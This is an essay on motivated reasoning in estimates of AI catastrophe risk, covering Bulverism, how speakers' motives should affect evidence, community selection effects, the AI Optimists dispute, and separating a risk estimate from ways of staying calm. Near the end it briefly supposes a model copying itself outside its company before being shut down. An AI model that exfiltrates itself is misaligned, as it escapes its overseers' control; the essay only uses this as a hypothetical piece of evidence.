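C. S. Lewis named a common version of the fallacy in his 1940s essay "Bulverism". Its imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver, is five when he hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he never has to refute anyone again, since he can assume that his opponent is wrong and go straight to explaining how he came to make the mistake.

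Lewis's other example is closer to Ruth's case. A man does his accounts and concludes that he has a large bank balance. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, someone has to check the figures rather than study his psychology. His wishes matter only if the arithmetic is wrong, in which case they may help explain the mistake.

A forum essay on why people dismiss AI risk shows how easy it is to start with their psychology instead of their arguments. It describes three invented but believable people: a manager who hopes AI will pay for his wife's dream house, a scientist who has coped with stress since childhood by denying it, and a young researcher who skips her slides about extinction after hearing two confident speakers. The writer acknowledges that there are also rational arguments for dismissing the risk, but leaves them out. A reader who forgets that caveat could come away with a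 psychological explanation for every optimist's view without having answered any of their arguments.

People are suspicious of pessimists too. Scientific American reported that some researchers distrusted the framing of AI Impacts' survey because its funders included backers of effective altruism, a movement that has supported campaigns on AI's existential risks. The funding is a reason to examine the questions, but AI Impacts got steady medians from different wordings, which is better evidence about the framing than who funded the survey.

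### What a motive does to evidence

Lewis's rule works best when someone can check the sum. Ruth often has to take people's word, and then their motives do matter. In an example with invented probabilities, she thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is safe and hears one of three people give an opinion.

| Speaker | Says "safe" if it is safe | Says "safe" if it isn't | Ruth's 50% after "safe" | After "unsafe" |
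|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with nothing at stake | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Company spokesperson | 98% | 90% | 52% | 17% |
| Campaigner who raises money through alarm | 10% | 2% | 83% | 48% |

Ruth should give almost no weight to either the spokesperson's reassurance or the campaigner's warning, because she would probably have heard both whether or not they were true. But when either of them speaks against their own interest, she should adjust her beliefs slightly more than she would if the reviewer said the same thing.

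Some people at AI companies do sound alarmed. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) described being frightened by the progress of the technology his company was building, and pointed to signs that its latest model sometimes seemed aware of being a tool. The table's figures imply that a warning like this should count for a lot. They probably overstate its weight, because a warning can also advertise how powerful a product is, and an employee may sincerely hold a view that happens to suit the company.

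If the spokesperson publishes an argument that Ruth can check, the spokesperson's motive doesn't matter for the steps she checks, but it still matters for the rest. She may be able to confirm that a test was sound without knowing how many other tests the company ran and didn't disclose, so she should give the result less weight to account for that selection, as Demski advises with one-sided arguments. The same applies to her own rebuttals. Sam can check whether each one is valid, but he has to trust that she didn't leave out better replies to them.

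### How one-sided suspicion moves an estimate

Suppose Ruth takes her friends' advice and counts all good news at half strength. She starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and reads four good items and four bad ones, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. The bad items multiply her odds by 16 and the good ones should divide them by 16, so an unbiased reader would end back at 10%.

Half strength means half the change in log odds, so each good item now divides her odds by √2 instead of 2, and all four together divide them by only 4:

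odds = 1/9 × 16 ÷ 4 = 4/9

This puts her probability at 31%. A second batch of equally balanced news would raise it to 64%, and a third to 88%. If she had instead halved the weight of the bad news, the first batch would have lowered it to 2.7%.

Ruth could have predicted, before reading any item, that her policy would raise her estimate on average, which violates conservation of expected evidence. She might still feel that she was only being careful, since she never ignored or invented anything.

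Her friends could reply that she overrates good news, so the discount only cancels an error. That is true only if the discount matches the size of the error. Suppose she scores each good item at 2.5 when it deserves 2. Without a discount she would end at 4.4%, which is too low. With the discount she would end at 22%, which is too high by about the same factor in odds. Correcting for bias requires some measurement of it, such as a record of how often she changes a rating after learning which way the news points.

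### Why someone might want to be pessimistic

People can want to reach an unpleasant conclusion. Herd lists motives on both sides. People deep in the debate about AI risk may be loyal to their group, or may want to be proved right once they have taken a position. They may see themselves as farsighted, or as willing to face the prospect of doom. Others may believe AI is dangerous simply because they fear change.

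Herd still thinks the pull towards believing AI is safe is stronger on average. Most people with high risk estimates are also technology enthusiasts, who believe that AI could save them and their families from disease and death if it went well. Herd reports being strongly tempted to give arguments for safety too much credit, because accepting them would leave Herd free to support building the technology. This is a reasonable guess, but it relies partly on introspection, and we couldn't infer from an average which way Ruth or any of her friends leans. Herd also worries that accusing only one side of motivated reasoning will polarise the debate, and suggests always mentioning the other side's motives too.

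Worried people often say they would love to be wrong. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum points out that this can mean two things. Suppose Tess puts the risk at 80%, and a surprising discovery then makes AI easy to control. She can celebrate, because 80% was reasonable given what anyone knew. She may be much less pleased to learn that the 80% rested on a bad argument from the start, because that would cast doubt on her judgment, and perhaps on her community and the years she spent on the problem. Her wish to be wrong is sincere, but she may still resist a correction that would embarrass her.

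Her career could add to this. If she works on AI safety and the risk turns out to be small, her work matters less than she thought. An employee of an AI company has the opposite problem, since a high risk would mean their work may be doing harm.

Even a trivial loyalty can affect judgment. Herd describes a 2026 experiment in which Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski gave people a personality test, told them falsely that they resembled a nation's typical character, and assigned them to that nation's team. This slightly but reliably biased how they judged misinformation. Friends, colleagues and a shared cause presumably have a stronger influence than a made-up resemblance to a nation, though nobody has measured how much stronger for judgments about AI risk.

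A community can also be too pessimistic without anyone in it reasoning badly. Suppose equal numbers of people who read the arguments about AI conclude that the risk is 2%, 10% and 40%. More worried people are more likely to take up AI safety, so suppose 1%, 5% and 20% of these groups do so, respectively. Then 77% of those who join the field come from the most worried third, and their median estimate is 40%, compared with 10% among all readers. Companies racing to build AI attract less worried people, so their staff may be too relaxed about the risk.

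A community can add to this selection by choosing whom to ask. One reader of *Survey of AI safety* complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of beliefs, given them memos by prominent members of that cluster, polled them, and presented the results as agreement among leaders in the field. The reader guessed that the cluster represents about 30% of thinking on the subject. An outsider who took the poll as a summary of expert opinion would mistake one school of thought for the whole field.

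### The "AI optimists"

In late 2023 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, launched a website called AI Optimists with an essay titled "AI is easy to control". They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, "a tail risk worth considering". People who responded tried, with mixed success, to discuss its argument without first assuming that something was wrong with the optimists.

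In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes (2023) strongly disagreed with Pope and Belrose's essay but welcomed it as substantive, and contrasted it with the personal attacks that were becoming more common on both sides.

Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, called Belrose and Pope's essay unimpressive after only skimming it. Belrose and Pope had described AI systems as "white boxes", but Soares objected that having access to a model's internal numbers is very different from understanding them. They had also argued that human values are easy to learn, and Soares replied that an AI may know what people want without caring about it.

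Pope answered that Soares had misread both points. The first was that training can use a model's internal numbers to shape its behaviour even if nobody understands them. The second was that Pope and Belrose expected an AI to absorb human values before it became capable of destroying civilisation. Pope then suggested that Soares had mistaken the essay's arguments for ones he had already dismissed, and had repeated his old answers. This was a guess about Soares's psychology, but Pope labelled it as speculation and made it only after identifying the errors, which is the order Lewis recommended.

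Commenters also argued over the name "the Optimist community", which Belrose had mentioned. One asked her not to invent a tribe, since most people who think about AI don't sort themselves into optimists and pessimists. Another replied that the existing communities plainly were pessimistic and that the name was a reaction to them. The first disagreed and quoted several well-known members of those communities expressing hope.

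Part of the trouble was that "optimist" can mean someone who thinks disaster is unlikely or someone with a hopeful temperament, and a cheerful person might put the risk at 60%. One novelist criticised the label by defining optimism as giving good outcomes more weight than they deserve. Anyone who accepts both that definition and the label has admitted to bias. Belrose answered that she and Pope meant only a belief that AI will be fairly easy to align, together with some ethical and political values. Another reader noted that people on the same forum regularly called themselves pessimistic without anyone treating that as an admission of bias.

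Belrose also said that AI safety experts are self-selected for pessimism, and that she was working on an explanation of why so many people were too worried. The example of the 40% median shows that this selection is plausible. But it would be Bulverism (explaining why people hold a view instead of showing that it is wrong) to use the selection in place of an argument that AI is easy to control, or to dismiss her 1% estimate because the website was called AI Optimists.

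### How communities treat people who become less worried

If worried communities punish members who lower their estimates, then some people who still put the risk at 30% may privately believe it is lower. Nobody appears to have tested this with a survey or an experiment. The closest work is AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, which compared alignment researchers' own views with what they expected their colleagues to think. The researchers significantly overestimated how much their community values high intelligence. They may also misjudge their colleagues' tolerance, so a researcher afraid to announce a lower estimate might get a friendlier reception than expected.

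The only other evidence is personal testimony, which is mixed. One forum writer felt pressure from friends to accept Soares's criticism of multiplying the probabilities of many steps, but wanted to give it some weight and keep thinking. Another commenter, who leans sceptical, disputed someone else's complaint of massive social pressure. This commenter had mostly felt ignored, not unfairly attacked or censored.

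A founder of Mechanize, an AI startup, reported that a prominent effective altruist had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor". Several people in the discussion thought this was unreasonable. Others said the objection was that he had used knowledge gained at an organisation with AI safety funding to speed up AI. He denied misusing any funding. The anger was about what he did, so the case is weak evidence of how people react to lower estimates of AI risk.

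Pressure can also push estimates down. A respondent commenting on *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled feeling uneasy in 2020 about giving their true probabilities in a survey about AI, because they feared making the community look weird. They gave them anyway, but had also noticed that in two conversations they gave unusually low probabilities that powerful AI would arrive early.

Money is easier to observe than disapproval. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, held a contest for essays that might change its views. It received 135 submissions and divided $225,000 among six winners (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Pope won one of the two first prizes, and other winning essays argued that deceptive AI is less than 1% likely by default and that training AI to imitate people is probably safe.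 Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the tournament in which superforecasters saw little risk, and called the results the best recent challenge to its own worldview.

So at least one worried institution paid people to disagree with it, though that doesn't show that it changed its mind. Schukraft said that the judges didn't endorse every conclusion, and a reader who asked on the announcement's forum version how far the funder had updated was told that it had no single view on these questions. A prize for an outsider's essay also doesn't show how colleagues would treat one of their own whose risk estimate fell from 30% to 10%.

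Researchers could test whether readers are more suspicious of optimism by writing one explanation for a change of mind that fits a change in either direction. They would tell half the readers that the writer's risk estimate had risen from 10% to 30%, and the other half that it had fallen from 30% to 10%. If readers rated the writer whose estimate fell as less careful or less trustworthy, the difference couldn't come from the quality of the explanation.

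### When one mistake costs more than the other

The friends are right in their last argument that the costs may be unequal, but that should affect what Ruth does, not what she believes. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20 units if a catastrophe is coming. It is worth taking whenever the risk is above 5%, so she should take it if her estimate is 10%. If she first raises her estimate to 30% to be on the safe side, she will be willing to pay up to 6 units for a precaution that is worth 2, because she has counted the size of the loss twice.

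The novelist who objected to the optimists' label illustrates the difference well. Writing a fourth novel after publishers had rejected three was a sensible gamble, since the writer stood to lose little but time, and the book became a bestseller. Optimism about an unknown mushroom is a bad idea, though someone can honestly think the mushroom is 95% likely to be edible and still leave it in the woods.

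Padding also accumulates as people pass estimates along. Suppose Ruth believes the risk is 10%, but multiplies the odds by 1.5 for safety and tells Sam 14%. If Sam and Tess each do the same, Sam tells Tess 20% and Tess reports 27%. Engineers avoid this by calculating the expected load on a bridge and then applying a stated safety factor, so the next person can see how much caution the design already includes.

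The best reply is that people can't separate belief from action like this. An official who hears "10%" may take it to mean "it probably won't happen" and do nothing. The novelist admits that wanting to found a company leads him to convince himself it will succeed. He also admits that he may be overly cautious about AI, but thinks such caution does more good than harm.

This admission shows that beliefs and plans influence each other. Padding the estimate doesn't prevent this, because Ruth may come to believe the padded number and then add more caution to it. It would be safer to write down the probability before discussing what to do, and to tell the official both the probability and how much harm a mistake could do. "There is a 10% chance, and we should act at anything above 5%" is harder to mistake for reassurance than the probability alone.

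It is also unclear which error does more harm. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic, but undue alarm could also cause problems and missed opportunities. In *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink*, Olle Häggström (2024) treats both optimism and pessimism as distortions when they go beyond the evidence, and considers whether one does more damage. Too much optimism may lead people to release unsafe technology, while too much pessimism may make researchers and the public give up.

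Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, once thought Yudkowsky should have expressed his despair with more restraint, because it might demoralise researchers working on AI alignment. A chart by Chris Olah of Anthropic changed his mind. It showed how hard alignment might be on a scale from trivial to impossible, with building a steam engine and reaching the Moon in between. Researchers need to know roughly where the problem falls on that scale to choose the right work, and they can't learn this if experts soften their opinions to keep morale up. Häggström thinks Yudkowsky is overconfident but right to say what he believes, and by the same reasoning an expert who thinks the problem is easy is right to say so too.

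Häggström then separates pessimism about whether researchers can solve the technical problem from pessimism about whether companies and countries can agree not to build an AI that might kill everyone. Pessimism about an agreement can be self-fulfilling. Suppose two companies would each hold back if they thought the other was at least 60% likely to do the same, and race otherwise. Both hold back if they put that chance at 70% and race if they put it at 40%, and in either case the outcome seems to confirm their estimate.

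Häggström therefore considers undue pessimism about cooperation more dangerous than undue pessimism about the technical problem, although he allows that the second can discourage people too. He especially criticizes a 2024 report by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, which recommended that the United States race ahead. The report was hopeful about alignment but treated Chinese restraint as impossible without overwhelming American superiority, and Häggström objects to both the optimism and the pessimism.

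### A rule for both directions

Ruth and her friends could agree to review any change that multiplies or divides someone's odds by two or more. For someone at 10%, that means a rise to about 18% or a fall to about 5%. The reviewer would check the reasons first, and consider motives only for the parts nobody can check. Estimates that haven't moved for a year would get the same review, because a person can also be motivated to keep a belief unchanged.

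Anyone who discounts a claim because of the speaker's motive should write down the size of the discount and apply it to anyone with an equally strong motive on the other side. If Ruth's friends treat a company's reassurance as worth a factor of 1.09, they should give the same weight to a warning from a campaigner whose salary depends on people being alarmed. Otherwise, they need to explain why the campaigner is more reliable, and "pessimists have no reason to fool themselves" isn't an adequate explanation.

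## Can you choose to feel calmer without lowering the estimate?

If Ruth shouldn't raise her estimate to make herself careful, she also shouldn't lower it to feel calmer. In January her estimate and her fear seemed inseparable. She couldn't sleep while her estimate was 30%, and the obvious way to sleep again was to lower it.

One proposal is to keep two entries in a notebook. The first records how likely she thinks a catastrophe is, and she may change it only in response to evidence or after finding a mistake. The second records how she plans to live with that estimate: what she reads, when she talks about AI, and how she spends her money and evenings. She may change the second entry for any reason, including that she is tired of being frightened. In April, for example, she might write "30%" in the first entry and "no AI news until July" in the second.

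### Believing something for its benefits

The proposal assumes that comfort is a bad reason to believe something, a claim philosophers have disputed since the nineteenth century. *Equal treatment for belief* (Rinard, 2018) cites the two classic positions. William Clifford held in 1877 that it is wrong to "believe on insufficient evidence", while William James argued in 1896 that going beyond the evidence is sometimes acceptable and even advisable.

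Suppose someone offers Ruth £1,000 to believe that the risk from AI is 10%. She now has a reason to want that belief, but she has learned nothing about AI. Philosophers call evidence the right kind of reason for a belief and a bribe the wrong kind. Better sleep is also the wrong kind, because it is a benefit of holding the belief rather than evidence for it.

Susanna Rinard thinks the benefits of a belief can still count as reasons to hold it. *No Exception for Belief* (Rinard, 2017) describes a machine with three buttons. One takes you to a rainforest, one plays a favourite album, and one makes you believe in an afterlife, although your evidence is strongly against it. All three would make you happier. If it is rational to press the first two for that reason, Rinard sees no need for a special rule against the third. She also describes a patient who is more likely to survive an illness if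 she believes she will.

A belief can be pleasant and still be bad to have, so this view doesn't defend wishful thinking. Rinard wishes she would sprout wings if she jumped off her roof, but believing it would be disastrous. She expects people to do best with true beliefs in most ordinary cases, such as planning for retirement.

The patient's optimism improves her chances, but Ruth's would not make AI safer. It would only help her sleep, and it might lead her into bad decisions. Suppose good sleep is worth 10 units to her and an estimate that is too low would do her 4 units of harm. Talking herself down to 10% then gains her 6. If she could sleep just as well at 30% by changing her evenings, and the inconvenience took away 1 unit, she would gain 9. So even on Rinard's view she should prefer the two entries, as long as she can get the calm without the lower number.

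In *Evidentialism Doesn’t Make an Exception for Belief*, Singh replies that Rinard compares belief with the wrong things. Her examples, such as wearing a raincoat and mowing the lawn, are actions or depend on actions, which benefits can justify. Belief is more like fear, hope or regret. Danger makes fear appropriate, but a reward for being afraid does not. Regret can be rational even when it does no good, if there is something to regret. If belief works the same way, then evidence alone makes it rational, and it needs no special rule. *An Epistemic-Practical Dilemma for Evidentialism* (2024) describes a middle position, held by others, in which both evidence and benefits can be reasons for belief.

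Singh's reply raises a problem for Ruth's second entry. If danger makes fear appropriate, perhaps she ought to be afraid at 30%, and calm would be a mistake too. Rinard mentions, but doesn't defend at length, the opposite view that guilt or anger may be best avoided if it would do enough harm, even when someone really has done wrong. Ruth doesn't have to settle this, because her second entry is mostly actions. Even if fear is the right response whenever she thinks about AI, she can still decide not to think about it at eleven at night.

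### How would she change the belief?

Ruth has no machine that can change her beliefs at the press of a button. In *A New Argument for Evidentialism*, Shah observes that when people ask themselves whether to believe something, they immediately feel they must look for evidence that it is true. He argues that this reflects what belief is, and that only evidence can be a reason to believe something. Rinard thinks this assumes the point in dispute, since someone who knows there is no afterlife could still wonder whether to press a button that would make them believe in one.

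Without the button, Ruth would have to do it indirectly. Rinard suggests paying selective attention to the evidence or, following Pascal, spending time with certain people. These are the habits Ruth has been trying to catch in herself. Rinard also imagines a pill that gives a person evidence for a helpful belief and erases the memory of why they took it. That person would sincerely cite the evidence, just as Ruth cites her rebuttals.

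Rinard thinks that inconclusive evidence can sometimes leave people free to choose what to believe. If a friend who promised to quit smoking buys cigarettes and says they were for an uncle, you might be able to believe this or doubt it, and choose whichever would be better for the friendship. The evidence about AI is at least as inconclusive. But Ruth's first entry is a probability, so she doesn't have to choose between believing and doubting. Unclear evidence about the cigarettes might still support an estimate of 60% better than one of 20%.

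Rinard herself separates asking whether something is true from asking whether to believe it. In her first entry, Ruth estimates only how likely a catastrophe is, so someone who agrees with Rinard could keep the same notebook.

### Acting on a premise without believing it

Alston's *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith* quotes the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's definitions of belief and acceptance. To believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true when you consider it. To accept it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise in deciding what to do or think, whether or not it feels true. People can choose what to accept, but they can't directly choose what they believe.

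Alston's example is the captain of the defence in an American football game. The captain thinks the other side will probably run the ball through the middle, but isn't sure. The players have to line up somewhere, so the captain accepts that the run is coming and positions them for it.

Bratman (1992) argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another. Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* gives the example of a lawyer who thinks her client is guilty. She may accept his innocence in the courtroom but not at brunch with her friends. Belief doesn't normally change with context in this way. Soter points out that it would be very odd to believe on Tuesdays but not on Thursdays that Mercury is the planet closest to the sun.

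Ruth can therefore keep her estimate at 30% and still accept, when she books a holiday, that next summer will be ordinary. If her 30% covers fifty years and she spreads the risk evenly, the risk in the coming year is about 0.7%, so the holiday makes sense even with the risk included. She shouldn't accept an ordinary future when she decides whether to support a law on AI testing, because that decision depends on the risk. She can safely accept a premise when she would make the same choice using her full estimate.

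She also can't use acceptance to excuse telling worried friends 14% and sceptical colleagues 6%. What she accepts may change with the occasion, but someone who asks for her estimate is asking what she believes.

Soter thinks acceptance leaves a belief in place but blocks its usual effects on reasoning and action, using the same mental mechanisms people use to regulate their emotions. Research on emotion regulation gives some reason to think people can do this, but it doesn't show that Ruth could keep it up for months with a belief that frightens her.

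### Feeling and estimate can come apart

When Carlsmith first worked on AI risk, the arguments persuaded him but he wasn't viscerally worried. He met many others like this. Most of them had accepted the arguments intellectually but still expected, at a gut level, that life would go on as normal. They weren't consciously protecting their mental health.

Yudkowsky's estimate is above 95%, yet he says he has simply decided to stay sane. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, he describes keeping an "epistemic-instrumental firewall", which separates factual questions from the consequences of believing the answers. He won't even exaggerate to himself how likely he is to get out of bed, although doing so might get him up. He doubts that his methods will work for nearly anyone else. His account is weak evidence about how to stay calm, but it suggests that a high estimate needn't bring despair.

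Medicine allows a better test because doctors can calculate some personal risks. *The impact of genetic counselling on risk perception and mental health* (Watson, Lloyd and colleagues, 1999) followed 282 women with a family history of breast cancer who attended four clinics in south London. A geneticist calculated each woman's lifetime risk from her age, how many of her relatives had had the disease, and how old they were when it began. The researchers asked the women about their risk before the appointment, just after it, and a year later.

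| | Before | Just after | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the correct figure for their own risk | 9% | 31% | 17% |
| Overestimated their own risk | 52% | 35% | 42% |
| Correlation between stated and calculated risk | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Worried about breast cancer frequently or constantly | 28% | Not asked | 23% |
| Called the worry a definite or severe problem | 18% | Not asked | 12% |

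The women's estimates became more accurate, though much of the improvement had faded after a year. An estimate counted as correct only if it matched the geneticist's exactly. At the end of the year, 61% could still say correctly how their risk compared with the average woman's.

Their worry changed less. The fall from 28% to 23% could easily be chance. The fall from 18% to 12% is less likely to be chance, so some women may have kept worrying about as often but found it less of a problem. Ruth wants that kind of change from her second entry. But the study had no comparison group without counselling, and 13% of the women received medication or psychological counselling during the year, so the genetic counselling may not have caused the change.

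Other results suggest that worry and estimates are still connected. Of the factors Watson and colleagues tested, including a woman's calculated risk, only her perceived risk predicted frequent worry. After a year, 43% of the women who had overestimated their risk throughout were worrying frequently or constantly, compared with 22% of the others. We can't tell from the study whether high estimates keep worry going or worry keeps estimates high.

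Women who had underestimated their risk didn't become more worried when they heard the higher figure. Watson and colleagues think this is most likely because the new figure never changed the women's view of their risk, so they probably hadn't done what Ruth is attempting. Someone who is calm after bad news may have come to terms with it or may not have taken it in. A year later, Sam could ask Ruth for her number without letting her look it up. If she remembers 10% and the notebook says 30%, she has stayed calm but no longer holds the higher estimate.

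An earlier American study did find that anxiety about cancer fell in the months after counselling. Watson and colleagues suggest that a single appointment may not be enough to ease some women's worries.

### Deciding how to live before estimating

Yudkowsky's *Leave a Line of Retreat* (2008) recommends imagining how you would live if a feared belief were true before judging whether it is. Someone afraid of losing their job would first take the loss as given, because the natural impulse is to think of reasons why it can't happen. They would work out how long their savings would last, look at other jobs, and plan what to do next. Then they would estimate the chance of being laid off.

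For Ruth, the procedure would go as follows.

1. She writes down how she would live if her estimate were 5%, 10% or 30%, without arguing about which is right.
2. She marks the plans that differ from one estimate to another.
3. She makes her estimate and enters it with the date and her reasons.
4. She takes the plans that go with that estimate as a draft of her second entry, and adds what she will read and how often.
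5. She sets a date for reviewing the estimate.

Her plans might look like this.

| | At 5% | At 10% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenings | No AI news after dinner | The same | The same |
| Friends and holidays | As now | As now | As now |
| Pension | Pay in as now | Pay in as now | Pay in less if the risk before she retires is above 20% |
| Helping to reduce the risk | Consider AI policy when voting | Also give £20 a month to safety research | Also give £50 a month and look again at retraining |

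Ruth may be surprised by how little changes. If she had assumed that she would lie awake at 30% and sleep at 10%, she had a reason to want the lower estimate. Once she has a plan for sleeping at 30%, that reason is weaker.

Suppose she had rated her life at 3 out of 10 if she stayed at 30%, and at 7 if she came down to 10%. With the plan, she rates life at 30% as a 6, so the gap shrinks from 4 points to 1. In an earlier example, the rebuttals deserved to halve her odds, and her wish for safety multiplied them by a further 0.52, which took her from 30% to 10%. If the pull on her log odds shrinks in proportion to the gap, the factor becomes the fourth root of 0.52, or about 0.85:

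odds = 0.43 × 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.18

This is a probability of 15%, much closer to the unbiased 18%. The proportional rule is only a guess, and nobody seems to have tested whether this kind of planning reduces bias about AI. The experiments with electric shocks make that effect plausible, but participants' only available relief was a comforting belief.

The plans that differ show where a motive remains. If retraining appears only in the 30% column and Ruth dreads it, she has found a reason she might prefer 10%. She could wait until a month after she makes her estimate to decide whether to retrain, or ask Sam to check her reasoning especially carefully.

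Yudkowsky's example also differs from Ruth's because a person who loses a job can find another, but nobody can recover from extinction. He points out that people adapt to misfortune better than they expect, and that newly quadriplegic people are less sad after six months than they had predicted. Ruth can't adapt to a catastrophe that kills her, but she may adapt to living with a 30% chance of one, which is all she is planning for. So the plan can't remove her wish for the world to be safe, and that wish would still pull her estimate down. She should also picture her own week at 30% rather than the catastrophe, because picturing the catastrophe could inflate her estimate.

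### An estimate with a date on it

Ruth is free to read less about AI. That is a choice about her attention, so she needs no evidence about AI to justify it. But she will see less new evidence, so she should write her estimate as "30%, as of 14 April" and treat it as increasingly out of date.

The rule that expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty gives a rough idea of how fast it ages. At 30%, her uncertainty is 0.21. If the truth about AI emerges evenly over ten years, three months should use up a fortieth of that:

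√(0.21 / 40) = 0.07

If Ruth had kept up with the evidence, her estimate would typically have moved by about 7 points by July and about 10 points by October. She doesn't know in which direction, so she should leave it at 30% until she has caught up. Three months may be a reasonable gap if no big decision is due. If she has to decide about retraining in June, she should bring the review forward.

When the review comes, she has to catch up on what she missed, including the bad news. She could choose the sources beforehand and set aside an afternoon for them. If she keeps postponing the review because she feels better, the break from the news has become a way of protecting her mood from evidence.

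Meanwhile, Sam could tell her if any of a few events she has listed in advance happens. If he is reliable, his silence is evidence that none of them has, whereas seeing no reports in newspapers she has stopped reading is not. Suppose one is her earlier example of a company shutting down a model that had copied itself outside the company. If the period she set for it ends without a message from Sam, her estimate should fall from 30% to 27%, as she worked out beforehand. If Sam had promised to report only good news, his silence should worry her slightly.

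### When calm leaks into the number

Carlsmith calls staying motivated and out of depression "a separate art" from working out the probability. He doesn't think trying to make AI doom more vivid is always productive, but he says the two tasks need to be woven together carefully. Ruth writes about them on separate lines in her notebook, but she may still mix them in her thinking.

Feeling calmer could lower her estimate, because a danger that no longer feels ominous may start to seem less likely. Acting on a premise may also make it more believable. A lawyer who spends months treating her client as innocent could come to believe it, much as people in Little and Nunnari's experiment moved towards proposals they had to defend.

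The way someone stays calm can also filter the evidence they take in. Yudkowsky is scornful of journalists who ask how he is coping, and one commenter on his essay warned that such contempt also shuts out any information they have. Ruth would make a similar mistake if she stayed calm by deciding that everyone who still worries about AI is hysterical.

She can check for leakage at each review. Suppose the evidence she has logged since April justifies multiplying her odds by 0.9, which would take her from 30% to 28%. If 18% now feels right, her odds have fallen by a factor of 0.51, so something she hasn't logged has multiplied them by a further 0.57. If she has noticed a real flaw in the case for catastrophe, she should be able to write it down. If she can't, she should enter 28% and leave her second entry as it is, but she can still feel as calm as someone at 18%.

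But a lasting mismatch between estimate and feeling may also mean that the estimate is wrong. Carlsmith thinks that people who say they believe something, but don't feel or act as if they do, should ask why. He now trusts his gut less about AI, because new systems kept feeling surprising even when they did roughly what he had expected. If Ruth has been untroubled by her 30% estimate for a year, she should re-examine the arguments at her next review, though her calm alone is no reason to change the estimate.

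Someone who needs to feel more urgency can use the same two entries. A campaigner who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% may work harder when frightened, and be tempted to let the estimate drift up to 30%. They could instead leave it at 10% and accept, when planning their week, that this year's decisions will be critical. If an official then asks them how likely a catastrophe is, they should give the first entry, 10%.
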